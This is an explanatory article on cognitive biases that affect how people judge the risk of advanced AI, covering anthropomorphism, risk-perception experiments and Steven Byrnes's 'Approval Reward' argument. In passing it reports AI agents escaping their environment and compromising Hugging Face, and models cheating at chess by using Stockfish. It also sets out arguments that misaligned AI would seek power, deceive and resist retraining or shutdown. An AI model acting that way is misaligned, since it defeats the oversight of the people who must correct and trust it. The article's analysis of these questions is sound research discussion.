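# Cognitive biases that make the scale of advanced AI risk hard to perceive

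## What it means to misjudge the size of a risk

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Some researchers think it carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They disagree widely about how large that risk is. Writers have separately asked whether people would recognise an existential danger if one existed. Psychologists have documented many errors in how people judge rare events, large numbers and emergencies. Some writers on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) argue that these errors lead people to underrate the danger from AI. Other errors could lead people to overrate it.

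Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, in the Jerusalem Post, reported that Neel Nanda of DeepMind gives a figure of at least 10%, which he considers "ridiculously high". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an Axios report on the public warnings of September 2026, noted that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Yet people carry on with ordinary life, even those who say they believe the estimates.

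The public may be calm about AI risk because people misperceive its size, or because many of them doubt the numbers, possibly with good reason. An engineer who gives an aircraft a one-in-ten chance of failure can cite test results and crash records, but Hubinger and Nanda have neither. According to Axios, a figure of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Public calm is therefore weak evidence of bias until we know how strong the case for the danger is.

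### The argument for the risk, and the main doubt about it

The argument starts from the fact that companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Developers train these systems rather than programming their aims directly, and nobody yet has a reliable way to make training produce the intended aims. A system that ends up pursuing other aims is misaligned. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off, so a capable misaligned system would tend to acquire those things and hide that it was doing so. If it could also outwit the people trying to stop it, they might permanently lose control of it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.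 *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quoted Pachocki and described an incident from the previous month, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment can fail, though it falls far short of a system that nobody can stop.

The main reason for doubt is that the argument depends on a series of claims about systems that do not yet exist. Critics find the last step, from wrong aims to the death of everyone, especially weak. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in a large survey that asked AI researchers about extinction. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey stressed "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which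 mechanism" and left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when. A doubter can add that engineers usually find and fix faults in weaker versions of a machine before they build stronger ones. Those who fear the worst reply that this stops working once a system can hide its faults, or if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover. Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous systems will give clear and survivable warnings.

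### Probability, severity and four separate failures

A risk has two parts, the probability of a harm and its severity, and considering only one gives wrong answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gives an example in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). A financial instrument earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. Its average return is 0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000, a loss of $10.20 a round. It still looks steadily profitable, and about half of the people who held it for 34 rounds would never see a loss.

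By the same arithmetic, even a low probability of extinction can matter. Roughly eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, more than the 60 million that Yudkowsky gives for the Second World War. That figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The loss of those future people separates an existential risk from a catastrophic one, a risk of very large loss from which humanity could recover. But the expected toll depends on the probability used, and if the true chance is one in a billion, it is eight people.

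People who write about this subject often confuse four different failures. The simplest is not believing the danger is likely. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate extinction risks because humanity has no memory of an extinction.

Someone can accept the probability of a catastrophe and still not grasp how large the harm would be. The extinction of humanity includes the deaths of one's own family, friends and country. Yudkowsky reports that people who would be horrified at a proposal to destroy Paris discuss extinction calmly, as if the subject belonged to novels and philosophy books. He offers this as a personal observation, not an experimental finding.

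Failing to feel a harm is different from misjudging its size. The physiologist Albert Szent-Györgyi said that he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead in destroyed cities, even though he understood the number. Weak feeling need not distort a decision made by calculation, but few people decide how to live or vote that way.

Finally, people may believe, understand and feel a danger and do nothing about it. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Figures like these don't settle whether the belief affects how people live, though *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, a 2026 post on the blog SmarterArticles, takes them as a sign that it doesn't. One person who gives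 up a chatbot does not noticeably slow the laboratories, so it may be sensible to keep using one. It could also be that ticking "somewhat likely" in a survey commits people to nothing.

Evidence about one of these failures is often little help in judging the others. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and that most did not name extinction. Their answers cannot be read as probabilities, because a researcher could put extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, an experiment on how much people would pay to prevent deaths provides evidence about how they respond to severity, but not about whether they judge likelihood correctly.

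### Heuristics, biases and calibration

Psychologists attribute many errors of judgement to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer quickly. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who founded this line of research in the 1970s. Most people think a random word of three or more letters from an English text is more likely to begin with R than to have R as its third letter, but the reverse is true. Words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park", and people treat ease of recall as a measure of frequency. This shortcut works most of the time because common things are usually easier to recall.

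A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, which can only be identified against a stated standard such as known frequencies or the rules of probability. Random errors tend to cancel out when many people's judgements are combined, but biased errors lean the same way, so asking more people does not help. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) uses a definition in which biased thinking distorts things "compared to some aspect of objective reality". In the letter R example, anyone can check that reality by counting words.

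Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A forecaster who says "70%" a hundred times is well calibrated if the event happens about seventy times. In a 1981 study that Yudkowsky describes, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead compared physicians' estimates of pneumonia with the outcomes for 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough. The physicians gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an average estimate of 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. The researchers could establish that these trained people had greatly overestimated the danger because they had many cases and later knew who was ill.

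### Finding bias when nobody knows the right answer

Nobody can run that check on AI catastrophe. Human extinction has never happened, could happen only once, and would leave nobody to score the forecasts, so there is no known frequency to compare an estimate with. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50% and adds, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), that he is "not claiming precision". Anyone who calls that figure, or a figure of 0.1%, biased needs some other kind of evidence.

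Contradictory answers can show that people have misjudged a risk even when its true size is unknown, because the answers cannot all be right. Yudkowsky cites a 1993 study by Johnson and colleagues, who asked American business students bound for Bangkok what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. One group would pay an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, a second $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third $7.44 for the complete trip. The complete trip includes the flight home, so whatever the true chance of an attack, insurance for the trip cannot be worth less than insurance for that flight alone.

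The prices don't show which group was wrong. The students who thought about a single flight may have pictured a bomb and offered too much, or those who thought about the whole trip may have pictured nothing in particular and offered too little. Similarly, if people rated a detailed story of an AI disaster as more probable than a vague one that included it, they would have made a mistake, but it would still be unclear whether the true probability was closer to their higher or lower answer.

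Another sign of bias is an estimate that shifts in response to irrelevant information. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A similar gap in estimates of the chance of extinction from AI would show that people had no firm estimate to begin with, but not that they were too calm.

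Most of the case that people misjudge AI risk rests on findings from other domains, and this is where it is most open to challenge. People on flood plains refuse insurance even when governments subsidise it heavily. This can be shown to be a mistake because insurers can work out a fair price from flood records. Concluding that the public neglects AI risk in the same way requires assuming that the danger is real and comparably serious, which sceptics reject. The findings from other domains are more useful for explaining how people would go wrong if the danger from AI were large, and they give no independent reason to think that it is.

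### Where the idea comes from

Yudkowsky's chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* set the pattern for later work. He argued that the errors found in experiments on topics such as bird conservation, gambling and student deadlines would also distort judgement about human extinction, whether from AI, engineered viruses or nanotechnology. He relied on general psychology because, he wrote, "there is not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks". He also warned readers against using his list to accuse their opponents of bias.

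In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Critch focused on the people who build AI systems, asking how they might fail to notice that an AI was beyond human control or wrongly conclude that it was safe. He wrote an overview of relevant biases for a research agenda, but cut it after a prospective co-author worried that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. The overview appeared years later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*.

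By 2018 many famous psychology experiments had failed to replicate, so Critch selected findings with a stronger record. One is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it, which a review of 208 experiments had found reliable. Critch goes beyond these experiments in inferring that developers who spend months with an AI system might come to trust it through familiarity alone. Critch acknowledged that people can also overestimate technological risks and so forgo real benefits, but deliberately left that side out, reasoning that AI researchers were well funded and generally optimistic.

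Roy-Stang and Davies, cognitive scientists at Carleton University in Canada, published a literature review in 2025 that extends Yudkowsky's list and adds possible remedies. They are more even-handed than he is about whether biases make people overestimate or underestimate the risk. They write that a film about killer robots could make AI seem more dangerous than it is, while companies that keep repeating that their products are safe could make it seem less dangerous. They chose biases by perceived relevance to alignment and dropped those for which they found weaker evidence or no meaningful example. That method is reasonable for a review, but it cannot establish which way people err on balance. Psychologists have named over 200 biases, and an author with a conclusion in mind could compile a credible list to support either view. Roy-Stang and Davies treat their claims about AI as predictions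 that still need testing. One experiment they propose would check whether people think it more likely that Meta will create human-level AI this century than that anyone will.

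## How people attribute minds and motives to machines

To judge how dangerous an AI system could be, people have to predict what it would do. Hardly anyone can do this from its code, so they guess what it wants and believes, as they do with one another, and expect it to act accordingly. This easily leads to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or motives to something that is not human. People may then overrate the danger if they imagine a spiteful machine, or underrate it if they imagine a conscientious one.

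### Moving triangles and chess programs

People attribute minds to things with very little prompting. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 women students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 saw the shapes as living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, the men fight, and the couple escape.

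Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 students, to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or similar. This fit the film, in which the large triangle repeatedly hit the small one and drove it against a wall. But the film didn't show why they were fighting, and the students supplied a reason. Half of them thought two men were fighting over a woman, while one saw an angry mother punishing her children for coming home late. A third group watched the film backwards. Nearly all of them still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

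This was a reasonable way to describe the film. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" themselves, because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for the general strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of a chess program. Predicting the program's next move is much easier if we suppose that it "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is under threat than if we work through its circuits. On the paper's reading of Dennett, this implies nothing about whether the program really has wants or beliefs.

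A chess player who reasons this way needs to assume only that the program is trying to win and that it is good at finding moves. The player goes wrong by also expecting the program to lose heart after a blunder, or to go easy on a child. Those expectations come from the player's own psychology, not from the program's goal of winning. The students relied on their own psychology in the same way when they explained the fight.

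### When people anthropomorphise

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain when people treat objects as persons. The first is knowledge about humans, and especially about oneself, which comes to mind most readily when people meet something unfamiliar. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 framework for research on robots, lists a human shape, a voice and gestures among the features that prompt people to use this knowledge. The other two factors are motives. People want to understand and predict the things they deal with, and they want company.

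Experiments support the idea that people anthropomorphise partly because they want to predict what things will do. In five studies reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found that people anthropomorphised more when they had a stronger motive to master their surroundings, for example because a nonhuman agent seemed unpredictable. This is a problem for judgements about advanced AI, because people would rely most on human psychology when they understood the system least. All three factors apply to chatbots, since they can be unpredictable, they talk, and some people use them for company.

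The theory does not predict whether people will imagine a friend or an enemy. The psychologist Justin Barrett argued that evolution may have favoured people who saw agents where there were none, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. This tendency could make machines seem more purposeful than they are, but his account includes no estimate of how far it distorts anyone's view of AI.

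### Three mistakes about machine motives

Alignment writers worry especially about three mistakes: attributing human motives to machines, assuming that something without feelings cannot pursue goals, and assuming that intelligence brings good values.

Yudkowsky discussed the first of these in his 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. He argued that people can use their own brains to predict something only if its behaviour has similar causes to theirs. For example, before 1966 some biologists believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. When Michael Wade later created laboratory conditions in which selection between groups could favour smaller populations, the adult insects evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. The biologists had expected restraint because people would find it an acceptable way to limit numbers, but whether people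 find a method acceptable has no effect on natural selection.

People can project cruel motives onto machines as easily as kind ones. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss one example, the claim that AI systems will resent working without pay and take revenge. They expect AI to destroy humanity, but they reject this argument because a machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuits that produce human vengefulness. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, also sees projection in their side's worries about deceptive AI.

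News coverage can add a human motive to an account of real AI behaviour. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), a Fortune article, reported on a study in which researchers had AI models play chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, cheated by using Stockfish to help them win. A photo caption said that AI "apparently doesn't like to lose at chess". The cheating matters for safety, but a system built to complete tasks may cheat because cheating works, without any hurt pride. The two explanations also predict different behaviour. A sore loser should cheat less when little is at stake, whereas a system pursuing the win should cheat wherever that is the easiest way to win.

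The second mistake is to conclude that a machine without feelings cannot pursue a goal, or cannot pursue one well. In 1989 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, told an interviewer, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He thought that surpassing human intelligence would take intuition and imagination. In 1996 he played an early version of IBM's Deep Blue, which gave up a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost to Deep Blue the following year. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions with a fairly simple rule, without imagination in his sense or any passion for chess. Moves that a human would call inspired tend to be moves that win, so a program that searches enough continuations will find some of them.

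Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI can behave as though it wants something, persisting through obstacles until it gets it, without feeling any desire. Deep Blue supports this only within a game of chess. If someone had unplugged it mid-match, it would not have resisted, because its calculations covered only the board. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, grants that a "crafty sentient AI hellbent on destroying humanity" could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as if it had preferences. The chess example cannot settle this question. The OpenAI agents that escaped their intended environment in 2026 are more relevant because they acted on other people's computers, but one incident does not establish that they had any lasting aim.

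The third mistake is to assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. Yudkowsky answers with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Some sceptics accept part of it. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument for AI danger he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge. Chess programs offer limited support for the thesis, since Stockfish is much stronger than Deep Blue but has not developed any concern for its opponents.

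Someone who believes that intelligence brings goodness can fairly object that chess is a poor test, because no chess program understands moral arguments, and a mind that did might be moved by them. Chatbots are a better test, and Freire and colleagues cite several studies in which people gave chatbots' answers to moral questions more credit than human answers. But a model trained on a great deal of moral writing could produce such answers by reproducing its patterns, and companies also train their chatbots to answer decently. Good answers therefore do not show that intelligence led to good values. It would be just as wrong to assume that intelligent machines must have bad values. The thesis leaves open whether training can produce good ones.

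Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI would know what its operators meant and not care. They also reject a familiar argument for danger, in which an AI blindly carries on with its task until it wipes out humanity, never realising that nobody wanted this. They think a system that was good at predicting the world would realise it.

### Experiments on perceived minds and perceived danger

These arguments concern how people ought to reason about machines. Two recent studies tested how people's beliefs about a machine's mind affect their sense of danger.

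Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), which stories about AI usually combine. They ran three pilot studies with 374 people and then four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about a fictional assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion lacked these capacities. The last two experiments used every combination of the autonomy and sentience descriptions.

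Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Afterwards they rated Corion's mind and answered three questions about whether AI in general was harmful, on a scale from 1 to 7. One item stated that robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
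|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Raised it by 0.28 standard deviations | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Raised it by 0.32 standard deviations |
| 3 | 741 | Raised it, explaining about 1% of the variation in answers | No detectable effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Raised it, explaining about 0.3% of the variation | No detectable effect |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in every experiment, but only slightly, by about half a point on the seven-point scale in the first two. It never increased support for banning advanced AI. It had a much larger effect on how much mind people saw in Corion, 1.47 standard deviations in the first experiment. People evidently change their view of one machine's mind far more readily than their view of the danger from AI.

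The results for sentience were less consistent. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's release before the third experiment may have changed how people reacted. They also suspected that labelling autonomy and sentience separately had confused people who normally think of them together, but sentience still had no effect on perceived harm after they removed the labels. Perhaps a machine that feels seems threatening only when people assume that it also acts for itself. In the second experiment, reading that Corion was sentient made people rate it as much more autonomous.

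Sentience did not have the more reliable effect on perceived harm, as it should have if people generally thought a machine needed feelings to be dangerous. This suggests that the second mistake is less common than alignment writers fear, but the evidence is weak because the overtime story invites sympathy for Corion and doesn't show Corion using its freedom against anyone.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 participants ask a chatbot for investment advice and then rate, on a single seven-point question, how risky it would be to follow that advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had a human photo or a picture of a computer, a human name or a code, and a friendly or a mechanical style of writing. They also asked participants how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how much they knew about finance.

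Participants who found the chatbot more human-like tended to think it more competent and reliable, and those who trusted it in this way saw less risk in its advice. The paper emphasises this result. But perceived human-likeness was also linked to higher perceived risk independently of this kind of trust. Overall, each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with slightly more perceived risk, about 0.08 of a point.

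These links varied with how much people said they knew about finance. Among those who said they knew little, an extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.09 of a point less perceived risk through trust, while the direct link was too small to distinguish from zero. Among those who said they knew a lot, the reduction through trust was 0.06, and the direct link added 0.16. So a human-like chatbot may slightly reassure novices but make knowledgeable people slightly warier.

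The experiment does not establish that human-likeness causes trust. Friendly writing made the chatbot seem somewhat more human, but none of the randomly assigned features reliably changed how much people trusted it. The link between human-likeness and trust comes from comparing participants who differed in other ways too. Someone who already likes AI might find a chatbot both more human and more trustworthy. Reani and colleagues write that their results suggest, but do not prove, that trust lowers perceived risk.

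Both studies measured reactions to a described or present-day system. Neither measured how likely participants thought AI was to cause human extinction, and a person could think a chatbot's investment advice is safe but still fear its distant successors. Extending the results to extinction risk would require an experiment that changed how participants thought about an AI's mind and then measured how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction.

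### Chatbots trained on human writing

Older warnings about anthropomorphism used examples such as natural selection and Deep Blue, neither of which learned to imitate people. A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, learns by predicting vast amounts of text, most of it written by people. That text reflects how people argue, apologise and defend themselves. Someone who expects a chatbot to respond like a person may therefore often be right, even though it has nothing like a human brain.

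A person can predict a chatbot's replies correctly even if the chatbot does not have a human mind. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple chatbot that made superficial but responsive remarks, and users credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues call the modern version of this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Descartes thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought. That was reasonable while only people could do it, but language models now can too, so fluent conversation alone is no longer enough to establish that a speaker thinks.

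Some attributions have better support than others. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and altering it changed the moves the model predicted. So it is reasonable to say the model "believed" a square was occupied, at least in Dennett's sense. The case for human-like feelings is much weaker. In a survey that Freire and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024, but 25% for 2034.

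The more important question for judging danger is whether a chatbot has stable motives. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating its conversation as role-play. On this view, a user who expects a kind chatbot to stay kind is predicting how a character will behave, and the same model can also play a ruthless character. Freire and colleagues report that the values language models express can change considerably with the wording of a question. People's values also vary with circumstances, but rewording a few questions rarely changes them as much.

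Treating a chatbot as human-like works best for predicting what it will write in situations that people have often written about. It is less reliable for inferring the chatbot's motives or predicting what it will do in new situations. Inferring a motive from polite conversation is especially risky, because a model can learn polite phrases without acquiring the concern that usually leads people to use them. Better evidence of a motive would be behaviour that stays the same when the wording changes, when nobody appears to be watching, and when misbehaving would help the model succeed. The models that cheated at chess failed a small test of the last condition.

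The inference that an AI will be human-like is weakest for a superintelligence that people could no longer stop. Nobody has observed one, and companies already train models to succeed at tasks in addition to imitating people. That training could make later systems less human-like. Even if the inference is correct, it might not be reassuring, since many people have behaved terribly when nobody could restrain them.

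## How concern for approval shapes expectations about AI

Most people care what others think of them, and can feel ashamed of cheating a friend even if the friend never finds out. It is easy to assume that any intelligent mind would feel something similar. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argued that this assumption lies behind much of the disagreement about AI. Byrnes, who also writes about neuroscience, traces concern for approval to one part of the brain's reward system. He expects some future AI systems to have nothing like it, and thinks people find such systems hard to believe in because they have always had this concern themselves.

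Byrnes's December 2025 essay describes two camps. One expects powerful AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly unless somebody discovers how to prevent that. The other replies that neither people nor chatbots usually behave this way. Byrnes belongs to the first camp, but he thinks it should explain to the second why humans are not ruthless. He is not satisfied with the common answer that people just aren't clever or reflective enough.

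### A reward for other people's approval

Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement-learning system, one that learns to repeat whatever brings it reward. Engineers who build such a system write a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. Evolution supplied the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad, makes food good when a person is hungry, and covers dozens of other things. Byrnes calls one part of this function Approval Reward.

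The signal is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Suppose you are talking to Zoe. If she seems to feel good, your brain gives you a small reward, and if she seems to feel bad, a small punishment. You learn to want Zoe to like you and what you are doing. The signal then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Someone who washes up before the rest of the household wakes up may feel pleased at once because she pictures their reaction.

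Byrnes attributes much of human behaviour to this signal, including why people follow norms and take pride in doing so, seek credit, avoid blame, chase status and punish rule-breakers. He thinks it probably fires thousands of times a day in most people. He considers it a mixed good because it also encourages flattery and squabbles over status.

Because the observer is imagined, the reward can depend on your thoughts. Your brain has access to them even though Zoe doesn't, so a plan to cheat her can feel bad before you act on it. People form preferences about their own desires in the same way. Byrnes thinks they mostly want to have the desires that their friends and heroes would admire.

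Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following a rule, hoping that it will come to value rules. He expects the robot to learn something closer to a desire for her to notice its obedience, which gives it no reason to obey when she is away. If the robot could see the button, it might learn to want the button pressed, and eventually grab it. Parents, like the engineer, can praise and punish only what they see, yet most children develop a conscience. According to Byrnes, this is because a child's brain also generates its own reward in response to what the child is thinking, while the robot's reward depends only on what the engineer observes.

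People's concern for approval is so constant that they hardly notice it. Byrnes compares them to a fish puzzling over what "water" could be, but this overstates the difficulty, since readers of crime novels easily imagine someone who does not care about approval. Byrnes thinks people should approach AI by treating such a character as the normal case and looking for a special explanation of why everyone else does care, which readers rarely do.

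### From a human drive to a mistake about AI

Set out as premises, the argument is short:

1. Nearly all humans have an innate drive to win the approval of others, real or imagined.
2. This drive produces many of our intuitions about what intelligent beings want and do.
3. Some future AI systems will lack the drive.
4. Our intuitions will therefore mislead us about those systems.

This alone does not imply that the systems would be dangerous. To argue that they would be, Byrnes claims that they would instead be guided by consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions only by how well they bring about a wanted future state. A pure planner of this kind would lie whenever lying served its goal better than telling the truth.

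Alignment writers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of such planners to seek money, computing power and protection from shutdown, whatever their goals. They would also try to keep their goals unchanged. A human scientist who wants to cure cancer could also use more money and a longer life, but she would be ashamed to steal the money. Byrnes's planner would reject theft only if it expected theft to set back the cure.

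Byrnes thinks that whether a future AI has the Approval Reward drive depends on how people build it. If it learns mainly by reinforcement, it will lack the drive unless programmers put it into the reward function. They don't know how to do this, partly because nobody has worked out the details in humans, and almost all reward functions in the research literature score outward behaviour. An AI would also not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among humans. Some theorists picture advanced AI as a utility maximiser, an agent that ranks possible outcomes on a fixed scale and acts to reach the highest. Byrnes cannot see how such an agent could have Approval Reward. Language models are different because they learn from human writing, and he accepts that they show some of the behaviour typical of the drive.

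Byrnes calls the presence or absence of Approval Reward a crux, a question on which many other disagreements depend. He says he is not offering a proof of doom. If engineers found a way to make nearly all advanced AIs value norms for their own sake, he writes, pessimists like him would be the ones with a misleading picture of AI.

### Six intuitions

The essay applies the idea to six things that people find natural but that many alignment researchers do not expect of AI. One is that values change. Someone who wanted to be rich at twenty and wants to teach at forty usually calls this growth. Because people mostly want the desires that others would admire, and others admire growth, they feel little need to protect their current desires. An AI that wants to cure cancer but doesn't care whether others admire its desires has a reason to keep that goal until the job is done, because it would cure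 less cancer without it. It would therefore have a reason to resist retraining.

People also feel that their considered desires come from somewhere higher than their urges. A person can crave sweets and wish she didn't, or dislike homework and wish she liked it. Byrnes reports that Jeff Hawkins, who has written about both brains and AI, dismisses the risk of extinction partly because he believes urges and desires come from different parts of the brain. Byrnes thinks both come from the same reward system, and that approval produces most of the desires people endorse. Reflection might not lead a superintelligence to outgrow a bad goal, as some people hope it would. A person who reflects on a craving can side with her wish not to have it, but an AI that wanted only to raise a company's profits would have no second standard by which to judge that goal, so reflection would only make it better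 at raising profits.

Deference seems equally natural. If you are helping a neighbour move a sofa and he hates the way you are doing it, you stop and try another way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has said that normal people would reason like this about helping any creature. Byrnes agrees, but attributes this reasoning to Approval Reward. Alignment researchers call an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown "corrigibility". An AI that cares only about getting the sofa upstairs would treat the neighbour's protest as an obstacle.

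The intuition about norms concerns whole societies. A family that buys a burglar alarm seldom wonders whether the installer works with burglars. If they did, they could check the firm's reputation, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the people who report it. Byrnes argues that no country could function with that much suspicion. Institutions survive because something like 99% of people (a rough guess) take pride in following norms and will make an effort to punish those who don't, so honest police officers can find and remove corrupt ones. Among AIs without the drive for approval, an AI auditor would join the fraud it was supposed to detect whenever it could gain more by doing so. Rules would then hold only if nobody, including the enforcers, could ever gain by breaking them, and Byrnes thinks no human society has ever had rules like that.

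*Foom & Doom 2*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, gives the fullest treatment of the intuition that using people as objects is abnormal. If an observer without social drives sees Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream a few minutes later, and nobody minds, she learns that queueing is possible and leads to ice cream. She has no wish to join the queue unless she already wants one. Most people would also feel something about Ahmed, such as sympathy because he looks sad, or a slight pull to do what he is doing. An AI without social drives could learn exactly what Ahmed wants and use that knowledge as a mechanic uses knowledge of an engine. Understanding feelings does not require caring about them. Byrnes gives the example of hunters and soldiers, who think hard about the minds of those they are about to kill.

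### Saving for a car

The remaining intuition is that ruthless planning is rare and suspicious. Byrnes has to explain how people still make long plans. He considers someone who saves for three months to buy a car, and thinks it is usually wrong to describe her as accepting something unpleasant now in return for something pleasant later.

Simple reinforcement learning works poorly when rewards are long delayed. Many such systems multiply a reward by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. If the factor is 0.99 and the system makes one decision a minute, a car three months away counts for practically nothing. Byrnes's other example is an eighteen-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in fifteen years. For a reward that distant to keep even half its weight, the factor would have to be about 0.99999991. The student has also never been a doctor, so her brain has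 no past reward of that kind to learn from, and something has to make the class attractive to her today.

The saver's immediate reward is pride. Suppose she turns down a restaurant meal tonight. To use invented numbers, she loses 3 units of pleasure by missing the meal and gains 4 from telling her friends how well the plan is going, or just imagining telling them. She is 1 unit better off this evening, even without counting the car she is saving for. Without the approval, she would be 3 units worse off, and only the thought of the car could keep her saving.

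Concern for approval limits which plans people consider. Someone saving for a car could have it next week by emptying her grandmother's bank account, but most people would feel instant disgust at the idea and consider it no further. A pure consequentialist planner would compare theft with saving on speed, cost and the chance of getting caught, and would steal if theft came out ahead. Similarly, an AI system told to obtain a new data centre within three months would not need pride to keep working on the plan, and would feel no disgust at fraud.

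Byrnes finds support in how people react to "earning to give", the practice of taking a well-paid job to donate the salary. Outsiders often assume that the donor really wants the money and status. He takes this as a sign that they can hardly imagine someone carrying out a plan that others disapprove of because of its distant results. But the suspicion may come from experience, since people who take lucrative jobs do sometimes invent noble reasons. He also observes that films tend to reserve clever, unconventional plans for villains. To avoid choosing convenient examples, he used the last two films he had watched, both from the Marvel series. In one, the heroes refuse to let a willing friend die to save trillions of people. The scene illustrates his point well, but two superhero films are a small sample.

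Readers disputed the essay's account of saving. One suggested that the pleasure comes from making progress towards something the person values, whether or not anyone would approve, and described ageing parents who took up exercise partly to please their child but mostly because they had come to think it worthwhile. Byrnes replied that approval is only one of many innate drives and that others can also support plans. For example, a hungry person may spend an hour fetching food despite feeling embarrassed about it. This was a concession, because the essay had said that the immediate motive is "almost always" approval.

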